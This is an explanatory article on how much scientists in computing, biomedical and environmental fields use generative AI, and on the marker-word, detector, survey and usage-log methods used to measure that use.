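# Generative AI in scientific research: how use differs between computing, biomedical and environmental fields

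## What counts as generative AI use in research, and which fields are compared?

Generative AI is a class of models that produce new text, code, images or data from a prompt. Researchers took it up widely after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists in a study led from Google, and nearly half reported using some form of AI every day. That would include both using a chatbot to polish an abstract and using a model to predict the shape of a protein. Computer scientists, medical researchers and ecologists use these tools at different rates and for different tasks. Comparing them requires deciding what counts as use and who belongs to which field, and the second decision is harder.

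### The technologies

A large language model (LLM) is a generative model of text. In training, it processes an enormous amount of writing and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. Given a prompt, it builds an answer one piece at a time, choosing among the likely continuations. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Ferrari, Conklin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Black Box*, raise this as a problem for ecologists who want others to be able to repeat their work. The basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, although companies add further training, web search and other tools that catch some errors. Scientists mostly use LLMs through chatbots and writing tools. A typical use is turning a methods section drafted in Portuguese into fluent English.

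A coding agent is an LLM with access to a computer. It can run a script, read the error message, edit the code and run it again, whereas a chatbot leaves the user to run the script. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from environmental science, in which a six-person team was building the Wildfire Resilience Index. The index combines satellite imagery, vegetation data and socioeconomic data to measure how well communities and landscapes withstand fire. The team began with general chatbots. Once several people were contributing code in two programming languages, they moved to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in LLM, and wrote a shared file describing the area covered, the structure of the index and the coding style they wanted. They restricted the agents to the project's own folders, and the lead scientist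 remained responsible for every major decision. The team reported that much of the benefit was tidier code, with a consistent style across contributors, better comments, and warnings about values that someone had typed directly into a program.

An image generator produces pictures from a text prompt or example images. An ecologist with only a few photographs of a rare animal might generate more to train a species-recognition program, though Ferrari and colleagues point out that the new pictures carry over any gaps in the originals. Commercial products increasingly combine image generation with other functions. Claude Science, a research assistant that Anthropic announced in June 2026, writes code, generates images and suggests laboratory workflows, according to The Scientist.

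Specialised models are AI models that researchers build for one scientific task. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. FourCastNet 3 produces a 60-day global weather forecast in under four minutes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Some specialised models are generative in the technical sense. Evo 2, for example, was trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA and can generate new genetic sequences. It still makes sense to separate specialised models from LLMs, because scientists use them for different work. Codreanu and colleagues compared an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models with logs of Gemini, Google's chatbot, and found little overlap in tasks. Scientists used the chatbot for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and the specialised models for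 predictions, classification and data generation within a discipline. The LLM data came from only one company's product, but the division is what one would expect from how the tools work.

Scientists also use "AI" to mean older machine learning, in which a researcher trains a model on labelled examples and it returns a label or a number, such as the species of bird in a recording or how much a river will rise. Ecologists have worked this way for decades. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) traces the spread of AI methods through the sciences back to the early 2000s, with exponential growth in nearly every field after 2015, so a rise in "AI papers" can mostly reflect methods that predate chatbots.

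Generative and non-generative AI sometimes do the same job. Ferrari and colleagues cite a comparison in which ChatGPT-3.5 and a non-generative algorithm screened papers for a literature review about equally well. To count the two kinds separately, they searched the ecology category of Web of Science, a large index of journals. They separated papers that mentioned generative AI or LLMs from those that mentioned only terms such as "machine learning" or "neural network".

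Searching abstracts for AI keywords is a reasonable way to count papers in which AI is part of the subject or the method. It misses an ecology paper based on hand-counted field data whose text was rewritten with ChatGPT, unless the abstract mentions it. In computing, the same search overcounts use, because many papers there study LLMs, and a keyword search has trouble telling these from papers written with an LLM.

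### Where AI can enter a research project

A research project runs roughly from an idea through reading, data gathering, analysis and coding to writing and review. Data gathering and analysis take the most time, at 28.6% and 27.6% of research time, compared with 16.0% for writing, according to SciNet, a catalogue of research tasks by the economist Lukas Althoff and a co-author. These figures come from *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean-language summary of an Anthropic study that relies on the catalogue. They are rough because the catalogue was built using an LLM.

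At the idea stage, a scientist can ask a chatbot for questions worth studying, or for weaknesses in a question already chosen. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. Those who were exploring often asked the model to propose directions, while those with a specific question usually brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Ferrari and colleagues would prefer ecologists not to use LLMs at this stage. They argue that good questions come from field observation and from colleagues who challenge ideas, and that many LLMs tend to agree with the user instead.

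Reading the literature is an easier fit for an LLM, which can find papers, summarise them, translate them and sort hundreds of abstracts into relevant and irrelevant. It can also help find "grey literature", the agency reports and unpublished studies that ordinary searches tend to miss.

People still have to do the physical work of data gathering, such as drawing blood or counting seedlings, but an LLM can collect data that already exist online. For example, iChatBio takes a plain-language request and compiles records from public biodiversity collections such as the Global Biodiversity Information Facility. Such tools can also help reconcile records that use different names and units. The user still has to find out how the original observers chose their sites, which is often missing from the online record. Generative models can also make synthetic data, which are artificial records or images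 that stand in for real ones.

Analysis and coding are hard to separate in practice. A researcher may ask an AI model which statistical test suits the data, then ask it for a script to run the test, and then for a chart of the result. A coding agent can do all of this in one session.

The usual term for generative AI use in writing is AI-assisted writing, which means text that an LLM drafted, translated or edited to any degree. The term covers both a paper in which an LLM corrected one paragraph and a paper that it drafted from start to finish, and readers usually cannot tell from the published text which they are reading.

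The last stage is peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a manuscript and advise an editor or conference committee on whether to publish it. Reviewers can use an LLM to summarise the manuscript or draft their report, and authors can use one to respond to the criticism. SciNet groups reviewing with teaching, outside core research, and Anthropic's main sample contains only core research tasks. A study's definition of research can therefore exclude peer review entirely.

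Some AI systems attempt every stage of research. Stanford HAI notes that in 2025 a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted a paper generated by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana. Much more often, a person uses a chatbot for one or two stages and does the rest as before. Many of those uses leave no trace in the finished paper, so any count of "AI use" depends heavily on which stages the people counting could observe.

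### Three groups of fields

Computing covers computer science and information science, including research on AI itself. Researchers in the field work mostly with digital material: programs, datasets and measurements of how a system performs. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which have fixed deadlines and committees of reviewers, and a paper at a leading conference is at least as prestigious as a journal article. They also routinely post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, usually on arXiv, a free online archive. A paper may therefore be available months before the conference takes place.

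The biomedical fields are medicine, health research and the laboratory life sciences. Researchers in these fields publish mainly in journals, and most of their preprints appear on bioRxiv for biology and medRxiv for health research. PubMed, a free index run by the US National Library of Medicine, collects the journal abstracts, which makes it convenient for studying how biomedical writing has changed. The work ranges from cell cultures to clinical trials, in which researchers give patients different treatments and compare the outcomes. Trials need ethical approval and usually public registration, and they can take years. Privacy rules limit where researchers may send patient data, including to chatbots.

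Environmental fields include ecology, environmental science and engineering, and earth and climate science. Some of these researchers spend long seasons in the field, while others rarely leave a computer because their data come from satellites or shared observation networks. Stanford HAI lists several such resources, including FLUXNET2015, which contains measurements from 212 sites of the carbon dioxide, water and energy exchanged between ecosystems and the air, and CAMELS, which describes 671 river basins in the United States. Climate scientists also run large simulations on supercomputers. Most environmental researchers publish in journals. Their preprints are spread across several servers, and arXiv has no environmental section, so climate papers there usually go under atmospheric and oceanic physics, and papers on animal populations under quantitative biology.

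### Who counts as an environmental researcher?

A scientist who measures how much carbon a forest absorbs, using instruments on a tower above the trees, could be classified under several fields. Stanford HAI discusses ecology under the life sciences, yet its table of Earth science datasets includes the tower networks, labelled "ecology". On bioRxiv, the scientist's preprint would probably be labelled "ecology", within biology. Liao and colleagues sorted their ChatGPT users into seven fields that include biology, engineering and "earth and planetary sciences" but neither environmental science nor medicine, so this scientist could fit at least two of them. The university may have put the laboratory in a department of "civil and environmental engineering", alongside people who design bridges.

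Many studies take their categories from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. It has 4 domains, 26 fields, 252 subfields and about 4,500 topics, according to *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026). OpenAlex treats "environmental science" and "earth and planetary sciences" as separate fields, and splits ecology between environmental science and the agricultural and biological sciences. A rate of AI use for "environmental science" may therefore describe mainly ecologists and pollution chemists, while a rate for "earth and planetary sciences" describes mainly geologists and climate modellers. Any difference between the two rates could be due entirely to this classification.

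Some studies start from OpenAlex but don't keep its fields. *SciNet* (Althoff, 2026) maps OpenAlex topics onto a different set of fields and subfields, and Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions, uses that scheme. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) does give environmental science its own field, with 7,775 papers compared with 3,398 in computer science.

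On preprint servers, by contrast, authors choose their own field label. In the set of papers behind *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), ecology makes up about 4% of the biology preprints, and "occupational and environmental health" is a separate label. A figure for "biology preprints" from a set like this mostly describes laboratory and biomedical science, with some ecology.

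The boundary between computing and medicine is also unclear. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) lists the topics that OpenAlex classifies as artificial intelligence, including "AI in cancer detection" and "Machine Learning in Healthcare". A hospital team that trains a model to read scans can therefore be counted under computing. Anthropic avoided one version of this problem by sorting sessions by research topic rather than by tool, so an ecologist's session spent debugging code is still counted under ecology.

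Authors are harder to classify than papers because they move between fields. *Classifying authors into career fields and subfields* (2026) describes an attempt to give each author in OpenAlex a single main field by averaging over that author's papers. The result matched an LLM's judgment, based on the author's institutions, journals and some paper titles, 80% of the time. Agreement rose to 96% when each author could have two fields. Most of the disagreement was therefore over which of two plausible fields should come first, and there may be no right answer for someone who models the spread of disease through wildlife.

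## How can anyone tell how much AI scientists use?

Researchers estimate how much scientists use AI by counting words that are unusually common in LLM output, running papers through AI-text detectors, surveying scientists, collecting authors' disclosures, and analysing logs of conversations with AI products. Word counts give a share of papers or sentences, surveys give a share of people, and logs give a number of conversations. Figures of 30% from one method and 60% from another may therefore both be right, and a difference between two fields may come from the methods used rather than from how much their scientists use AI.

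### Marker words

Some words became far more common in papers once ChatGPT was available. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) compared how often each word appeared in PubMed abstracts in 2024 with the frequency predicted from its 2021–2022 trend. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was only 4.5 percentage points higher than predicted, but this increase represents many more abstracts than the increase in "delves".

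Vocabulary also changes for other reasons. Use of "Ebola" rose sharply in 2015, and the pandemic made "coronavirus" and "lockdown" common in abstracts. Those words name what the papers were about, whereas nearly all the excess words of 2024 were style words, mostly verbs. A marker word is a style word that became more frequent after 2022 because LLMs favour it, and it could appear in a paper on almost any subject. As a check, Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, also counted "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs have no obvious reason to prefer, and found that their frequency barely changed.

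A word associated with LLMs is weak evidence that any single paper was written with one. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) counted 80 such terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. "Underscoring" rose from 0.4% of articles in 2021 to 17.2% in 2025. If LLMs caused the whole rise, they account for 98% of the 2025 articles that contain the word. "Enhance" rose from 28.1% to 65.3%, so by the same calculation LLMs account for only 57%, and a reviewer who took the word as proof of AI use would be wrong more than four times in ten. This matters less when estimating use across a whole collection of papers, because nobody has to decide which ones used an LLM.

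### From word counts to a share of papers

The simplest estimate is the gap between a word's observed and expected frequency in abstracts. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, then at least 4.5% of abstracts went through an LLM. The true share is probably much higher, since many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain the word.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get closer to the true share. They used about 1.2 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical articles. Take one marker word, and let q be the share of all papers that contain it at least once. Let β be the share of papers written with some LLM help, which is the number they want. The word appears in a share p_human of the papers written without an LLM, and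 in a share p_LLM of the papers written with one. Then q is a weighted average of the two groups:

q = (1 − β) p_human + β p_LLM

Solving for β gives:

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Anyone can count q. Nobody can observe p_human after 2022, because nobody knows which papers are free of AI, so Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to the word's monthly frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. They could not observe p_LLM either. But it is a share, so it cannot exceed 1, and putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible and β as small as possible:

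β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from earlier years predicted 33%. Dividing the gap of 0.17 by 0.67, the share of abstracts expected not to contain the word, gives 0.25, so at least 25% of abstracts were AI-assisted. The division is needed because a third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and using an LLM on those could not raise the count.

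Even 25% is too low if LLMs leave "these" out of many abstracts, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contain at least one word from a list of markers. In an invented example, half of all papers are AI-assisted, and each marker word appears, independently of the others, in 2% of human papers and 10% of AI-assisted ones. One word alone gives a lower bound of 4%. With 20 words, 33% of human papers and 88% of AI-assisted papers contain at least one, and the bound rises to 41%. With 40 words it reaches 48%, close to the true 50%. Going from 20 to 40 words makes the simple gap a worse estimate, shrinking it from 27 points to 22, because more human papers contain one of the words by chance.

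A list can also be too long. With 200 such words, 98% of human papers contain at least one, and the denominator shrinks to less than 0.02. Setting p_human half a percentage point too low would then raise the estimate from 50% to about 61%. To avoid this, Holzwarth and colleagues ordered 379 marker words by frequency, tried lists that ran from the rarest word up to various cut-offs, and discarded any list whose standard error was above 2.5 percentage points. They kept the highest bound that remained. Nearly all papers usually contained a word from the list that gave this bound, so p_LLM was close to 1, and they treat the bound as an estimate of β itself.

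Picking the highest of several noisy numbers could make the estimate too high, so they tested the procedure on simulated data. They generated 100,000 artificial texts per run with 500 marker words, set the true β themselves, and made each word 1.5 to 6 times as common in the LLM texts. The procedure recovered β to within two points at every value they tried. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but weaker evidence about real papers. In the simulation, they took the human word frequencies directly from human texts instead of extrapolating them from earlier years. They also drew every word independently, although marker words tend to cluster in real papers.

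The change of method raises the estimates a lot. For 2024, the new method gives 31% for biomedical abstracts and 52% for full papers, while earlier studies that used simple gaps found 12% to 16%.

Text length also affects estimates of AI use, because a paper counts as AI-assisted if an LLM was used for any part of it. In December 2025, 54% of whole methods sections showed signs of LLM use, but only 32% of random 255-word passages from methods sections did. A field with long papers could therefore appear to use more AI than a field with short ones, even if authors in both use an LLM for the same fraction of their sentences.

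### Estimating p_LLM from generated text

Another approach is to produce AI text and measure its vocabulary directly. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) did this for peer reviews at AI conferences in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*. Their human sample was reviews written before ChatGPT. For the AI sample, they gave an LLM papers and the conference's reviewer instructions and had it write reviews. They used the two samples to estimate how likely each adjective is to appear in a human sentence and in an AI sentence.

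They then treated the reviews they wanted to study as a mixture, in which an unknown fraction α of sentences comes from AI. For a sentence x, they calculated P(x), the probability of its particular set of adjectives if a human wrote it, by multiplying together the probability that each adjective in the vocabulary is present or absent. Q(x) is the same calculation for AI text. Their estimate is the α that maximises the sum, over all sentences, of

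log[(1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)]

Liang and colleagues looked for the mixture of AI and human text that makes the observed sentences most probable, without labeling any single sentence as either. Their error was less than a third of what they got by classifying texts one by one with a detector.

Papers are harder to imitate than reviews, since an LLM that has only a title will invent the results. To avoid this in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues had an LLM reduce human-written paragraphs to outlines and then expand the outlines back into paragraphs, which kept the content roughly the same. When they mixed known amounts of this text into human papers, up to 25%, their estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. The estimates were also 2.4% to 3.4% for papers from November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so very low estimates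 mean little. Using an LLM only for proofreading raised the estimate by about one percentage point, so the method mostly measures heavier rewriting.

The weakness of this approach is that the estimate depends on which generated text is used. An earlier version of the same study estimated 18% for computer-science abstracts on arXiv in early 2024, while Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, estimated 35%. They gave GPT-3.5 real abstracts from before ChatGPT with the instruction "Revise the following sentences" and recorded how the vocabulary changed. In computer science, the frequency of "significant" roughly doubled and that of "is" fell by 14%. They then calculated what share of abstracts would have to be revised this way to produce the vocabulary changes seen in real abstracts.

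Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of prompts and models, and a hypothetical example shows how that could happen. Suppose a word has risen from 10% of abstracts to 16%. If LLM text contains the word 43% of the time, the share of AI-assisted abstracts is 6/33, or 18%. If LLM text contains it only 27% of the time, the share is 6/17, or 35%. A light revision probably changes fewer words than rewriting a paragraph from an outline, so it takes more revised abstracts to explain the same rise. The units differ too, because Liang and colleagues estimate a share of sentences, and an abstract can contain one AI sentence among eight. Geng and Trotta say their 35% is a relative value. It could exceed 100% if scientists used prompts that change the wording more than Geng and Trotta's did.

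### Why word gaps mislead across fields

Comparing fields adds another problem, even with perfect counts, because fields already differed in how often they used marker words before ChatGPT. The table shows two invented fields. In both fields, half of all papers are AI-assisted, and an AI-assisted paper has the same chance of containing the marker word.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers with the word (p_human) | 10% | 30% |
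| AI-assisted papers with the word (p_LLM) | 50% | 50% |
| All papers with the word (q) | 30% | 40% |
| Gap (q − p_human) | 20 points | 10 points |
| Growth (q / p_human) | 3 times | 1.3 times |
| Lower bound from this word | 22% | 14% |
| True share of AI-assisted papers | 50% | 50% |

Field A appears to use twice as much AI as field B when judged by the gap alone. The lower bound makes the difference smaller, and the growth rate makes it larger. Only dividing the gap by the true p_LLM − p_human gives 50% for both fields. Thelwall and Kousha rank 73 journals by the average rise in the 80 terms they track, without correcting for p_LLM, so part of the ranking may reflect how authors in those journals already wrote in 2021.

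Estimates of AI use in mathematics may differ because marker words were rare there to begin with. Gray, who measured growth relative to earlier years, found a high rate of marker words in mathematics, while Liang and colleagues found one of the lowest rates of AI use of any field they studied. In the abstracts that Geng and Trotta used for their test, "significant" appeared about once per hundred mathematics abstracts before revision, compared with nine times per hundred in computer science. When a word is this rare, a few AI-assisted papers produce a large relative increase. Gray and Liang and colleagues also looked at different kinds of publication, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

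Pooling many words reduces the problem, because p_LLM then approaches 1 in every field. It may not remove the problem entirely, because a list that suits biomedical papers as a whole may fit some groups of authors less well. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore warn that some of their figures for individual countries could be too low.

Publication delay can also produce a false difference between fields. According to Gray, a preprint may appear a few weeks after it is written, and a journal article six to twelve months after. If AI use rose by two percentage points a month in every field, a field whose papers came out after one month would look 22 points ahead of one whose papers took twelve, even though scientists in both used AI equally. This favours computing, with its preprints and conferences, over medicine. Comparing only preprints removes much of the problem but leaves out scientists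 who never post them.

### When authors change their own vocabulary

In March and April 2024, several studies listed words that ChatGPT overuses, and the lists got a lot of attention. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" started to become rarer in arXiv abstracts that April, while "significant", a much less conspicuous word, kept rising. Because the drop began before GPT-4o came out in May, they think it was more likely caused by authors removing the words than by a newer model. Authors can also ask the LLM to avoid such words. When Geng and Trotta tried this with four well-known marker words, GPT-4o-mini used them less but didn't stop completely.

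The decline has since spread to more terms. In MDPI's full texts, 30 of the 80 terms that Thelwall and Kousha tracked became less common between 2024 and 2025. Newer models that overuse different words are also a plausible cause of this later decline. Whatever the cause, a study that relies on the best-known AI words of 2024 will underestimate AI use in 2026.

Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may be better at noticing unnatural phrasing and editing these words out. If so, estimates of LLM use could differ between two fields that use LLMs equally, because one has more native speakers.

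The opposite error occurs when people pick up the style themselves. Someone who reads "underscores" in every second paper may start writing it without AI. The human frequency then rises above the line from 2018–2022, and the method counts the excess as AI. If people writing on their own now used "these" in 40% of abstracts instead of 33%, for example, the lower bound in the earlier example would fall from 25% to 17%. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that human vocabulary changes less and more slowly than LLM editing changes the text. That seems right for 2023 and 2024. They concede that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with every year after ChatGPT's release, and nobody has a large, recent sample of papers known to be free of AI to check it against.

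### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector is a program that labels individual texts as human or AI. It can wrongly flag human writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). False negatives are now the bigger concern when estimating how much AI a field uses.

In a 2023 study in the journal *Patterns*, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, according to Working Educators. Current detectors do far better. Pangram, which sells one of them, reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on non-native English. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes an outside test in which Pangram's detector flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts.

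In the same test, Pangram labelled 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the health sciences as fully human, compared with 33.4% in the life sciences and 31.4% in the physical sciences. If half the abstracts in each group were AI-rewritten, Pangram would flag about 27% in the health sciences and 34% in the physical sciences, a seven-point difference between fields that use AI equally. One could correct for these misses, but only by knowing which models scientists in each field use, because the miss rate depended heavily on which version of an LLM had done the rewriting.

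How the author uses the LLM affects detection just as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The detectors missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text, The Decoder reported. When the LLM had to imitate a particular author, Pangram missed 10.1% and GPTZero 10.8%. One breakdown of the results shows 29 misses among 99 imitated passages of scientific writing. When a scientist asks an LLM to polish their own draft, the task is closer to imitating an author than to writing an essay from scratch.

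Much of the remaining disagreement concerns mixed text, which is probably the normal case in science. Pangram and GPTZero both have a label for it, and researchers must decide whether to count it as AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), false positives on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI and also accepted less confident classifications. They could not measure false negatives because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

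Two detectors can also give different totals for the same texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a comparison of Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI. GPTZero put the AI share at 40%, even with mixed text counted as AI. Nearly all the disagreements were over articles that Pangram flagged as AI and GPTZero did not.

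Many scientists draft in another language and have an LLM translate, which also makes a detector's figure hard to interpret for fields with many such authors. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that, according to Pangram's own documentation, AI translations are outside the scope of its detector.

### Surveys, disclosures and usage logs

Surveys can detect uses that leave no trace in the text, such as asking a chatbot to explain a statistical test. They count people, and the count depends heavily on what they are asked. Zhehui Liao and colleagues questioned 816 researchers in late 2023 and early 2024. Half had used an LLM to fix grammar or rephrase text, but only 21% had used one to draft paragraphs from ideas, according to Holzwarth and colleagues' overview of surveys. 43% had used one for direct writing of any kind, which covers restyling, summarising and drafting text. Gray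 reports that 9% did so "frequently" or "very frequently". These figures differ because they measure different uses and frequencies, so a comparison that counted anyone who had ever used an LLM in one field and only frequent users in another would be worthless.

The share of researchers who use LLMs can also be lower or higher than the share of papers they use them on. If 20% of researchers edit with an LLM and four authors each edit a manuscript, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them used an LLM, assuming that co-authors behave independently. But a researcher who tried ChatGPT on only one paper out of ten still answers yes to "have you ever used it?". People who find AI interesting may be more likely to fill in a survey about it, which raises the figure. Some users are too embarrassed to admit it, which lowers the figure, probably by different amounts in fields with different attitudes.

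One method is to count papers whose authors disclose that they used AI. A disclosure is good evidence that AI was used and can show what for. But disclosure counts are close to useless for measuring how common AI use is. Gray found only 1,551 disclosing articles among about 2.6 million in Web of Science for 2024, yet estimates that more than 10% of that year's papers had LLM help. Many publishers also exempt copy-editing, so an author can polish every sentence with ChatGPT and disclose nothing without breaking the rules. If disclosures are more common in medicine than in computing, the reason could be that medical journals have stricter disclosure rules.

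Usage logs record what people typed, so they are the best evidence on coding, analysis and other work done before a paper is written. A usage-log study uses software to sort conversations from an AI product by field and task. This sorting introduces errors, because a biology student's homework can look like research, and a request to fix a few lines of Python may not mention that the data are about fish.

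The main difficulty with logs is that they don't show how many scientists work in each field. If 100 computer scientists each start ten conversations a week and 500 biologists each start two, both fields produce 1,000 conversations, though the average computer scientist uses the product five times as much. Logs also leave out scientists who never use the product. To calculate a rate of use, a study needs the number of people in each field, and counting them raises the same classification problems as any comparison of fields.

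Each study also usually covers only one company's customers. Anthropic's analysis of research sessions covers people who chose Claude, and the study of 1,819 academic scientists covers people who chose ChatGPT. If programmers prefer one product, its logs will overstate programming's share of scientific use. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers to protect patient data will be missing from both studies, so logs probably undercount some of the most sensitive medical work.

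## Which fields use AI most for writing papers?

Computer scientists took up AI-assisted writing early, and in 2024 they clearly used it more than biomedical researchers did. By December 2025, however, about nine in ten open-access biomedical papers showed signs of LLM help, so no other field can still be far ahead. The evidence on environmental scientists is more limited, but by most measures they use AI at least as much as biomedical researchers, and by one measure they use it more than computer scientists.

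### Computing's early lead

Liang and colleagues made the clearest early comparison, using 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They estimated what share of sentences an LLM had substantially rewritten, so light proofreading barely counts. For computer science preprints on arXiv in September 2024, the estimate was 22.5% of sentences in abstracts and 19.6% in introductions. Electrical engineering came next, at 18.0% in abstracts. The increases were smallest in mathematics (7.7%) and 15 Nature portfolio journals (8.9%). Biology preprints on bioRxiv fell in between.

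Publication delay probably explains part of the gap between arXiv and the Nature journals. It doesn't explain the gap between arXiv and bioRxiv well, since both are preprint servers. That second gap is therefore decent evidence that computer scientists used LLMs more than biologists did. Environmental science was not one of the categories, so we can't use this comparison to judge how much LLMs were used in that field.

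In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published on PubMed in 2024. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this amounts to at least 200,000 papers. They also sorted papers into 39 fields by journal name, counting every journal with "neuroscience" in its title as neuroscience. In computational fields, such as bioinformatics, the share of LLM-processed abstracts was about 20%.

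Some of the heaviest AI use in papers classed as biomedical is in computing research. In one cluster of papers, on detecting objects in images with deep learning, the estimated share written with AI help was at least around 50%. Most of those papers appeared in *Sensors*, an engineering journal that PubMed also covers.

Computing has a smaller lead in journal articles. Gray tracked the share of papers containing at least two of eight marker words. In information and computer science, that share rose by 51% in 2023 and by another 56% in 2024, to 2.4 times its 2022 level. In the biomedical and clinical sciences, it rose by 30% and then 62%, to 2.1 times. Engineering had a larger increase than either, to 2.8 times. Gray's search left out preprints and conference papers, so the figures probably understate computing's lead.

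*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which uses more recent data, also ranks computer science first for LLM-generated text among four major arXiv categories. It covers 2023–2025 and uses a statistical estimator and the Pangram detector. Within computer science, the figures were much higher for review papers, which summarise other people's research, than for other papers. The estimator gave 21.4% for reviews and 14.0% for the rest, while Pangram gave 20.0% and 11.4%. These are averages over three years, including 2023, when LLM use was much lower, so they don't conflict with the higher figure for September 2024.

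### Most biomedical papers by the end of 2025

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 19% of open-access biomedical papers had some LLM help in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. For December 2025 alone, the estimate was 89%, with a standard error of three percentage points. The estimates for abstracts alone were lower, at 53% for 2025 and 68% for December.

Much of the difference between these figures and the 13.5% for 2024 comes from the method, since the older figure is a simple gap in word use. The change in method doesn't explain the growth, though, because Holzwarth and colleagues used the same procedure for every year and their estimate for full papers still quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

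Surveys make even an estimate as high as 89% fairly believable. Holzwarth and colleagues report that more than 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley used LLMs for writing assistance. The share of papers written with LLM assistance should be higher still, since a paper counts if even one co-author used an LLM.

The figure may still be too high for biomedicine as a whole, because it covers only open-access papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that AI-assisted writing grew faster in journals where at least half the articles were open access. Many leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, are mostly outside the open-access collection. Selective journals also seem to contain less AI-assisted text. Kobak and colleagues found a lower bound of 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together in 2024, about half the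 figure for PubMed as a whole.

Holzwarth and colleagues also kept only papers with an introduction, methods, results and discussion, which probably biases the estimate in the opposite direction. This rule excludes many review articles, and reviews appear to contain more LLM text in biomedicine too. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) searched the full texts in PubMed Central for "underscore" and forms such as "underscoring". In 2025 the word appeared in 44% of reviews and 30% of research papers, up from 4% and 3% in 2022. Reviews are longer, which gives the word more chances to appear, so the real difference is probably smaller than 14 points.

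### Discussions more than methods

Holzwarth and colleagues compared random 255-word passages from each section of papers to see where authors use LLMs. In December 2025, 68% of passages from discussions showed signs of LLM use, compared with 67% of abstracts, 59% of passages from introductions, 46% from results and 32% from methods. Discussion passages were about twice as likely as methods passages to show these signs, down from about three times as likely in 2023, when the figures were 10% and 3%.

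For passages taken from anywhere in the paper, the figure was 40%. If 89% of papers had LLM help, a bit under half of the passages in a typical AI-assisted paper show signs of it (0.40 / 0.89 = 0.45). This is probably an underestimate, since an LLM can easily write 255 words without any marker words. Even so, it suggests that most of these papers mix AI-assisted and unassisted text.

Liang and colleagues found more LLM-modified text in the abstracts, introductions, related-work sections and conclusions of computer science papers than in the methods and experiments sections. The pattern was similar in electrical engineering. Liang and colleagues suggest that researchers use LLMs for abstracts because the models are good at summarising. Researchers may also be more careful with methods sections, where changing a word can change what a reader thinks happened in the laboratory.

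### Environmental research is not lagging

Kousha and Thelwall searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, a large index of journals and conference papers, for "underscore" and its other forms. In environmental science, the share of papers with the word rose from 0.26% in 2022 to 3.84% in 2024, the highest 2024 share of any of the 27 subject areas.

Computer science grew fastest, by 3,580%, or about 37-fold, compared with 15-fold in environmental science, mostly because computer scientists had hardly ever used the word before. The subject areas just behind environmental science were at around 3.5% in 2024, so computer science cannot have been much above that and must have started at 0.1% or less. Environmental science therefore rose more in percentage points, by 3.6 compared with at most 3.4 for computer science.

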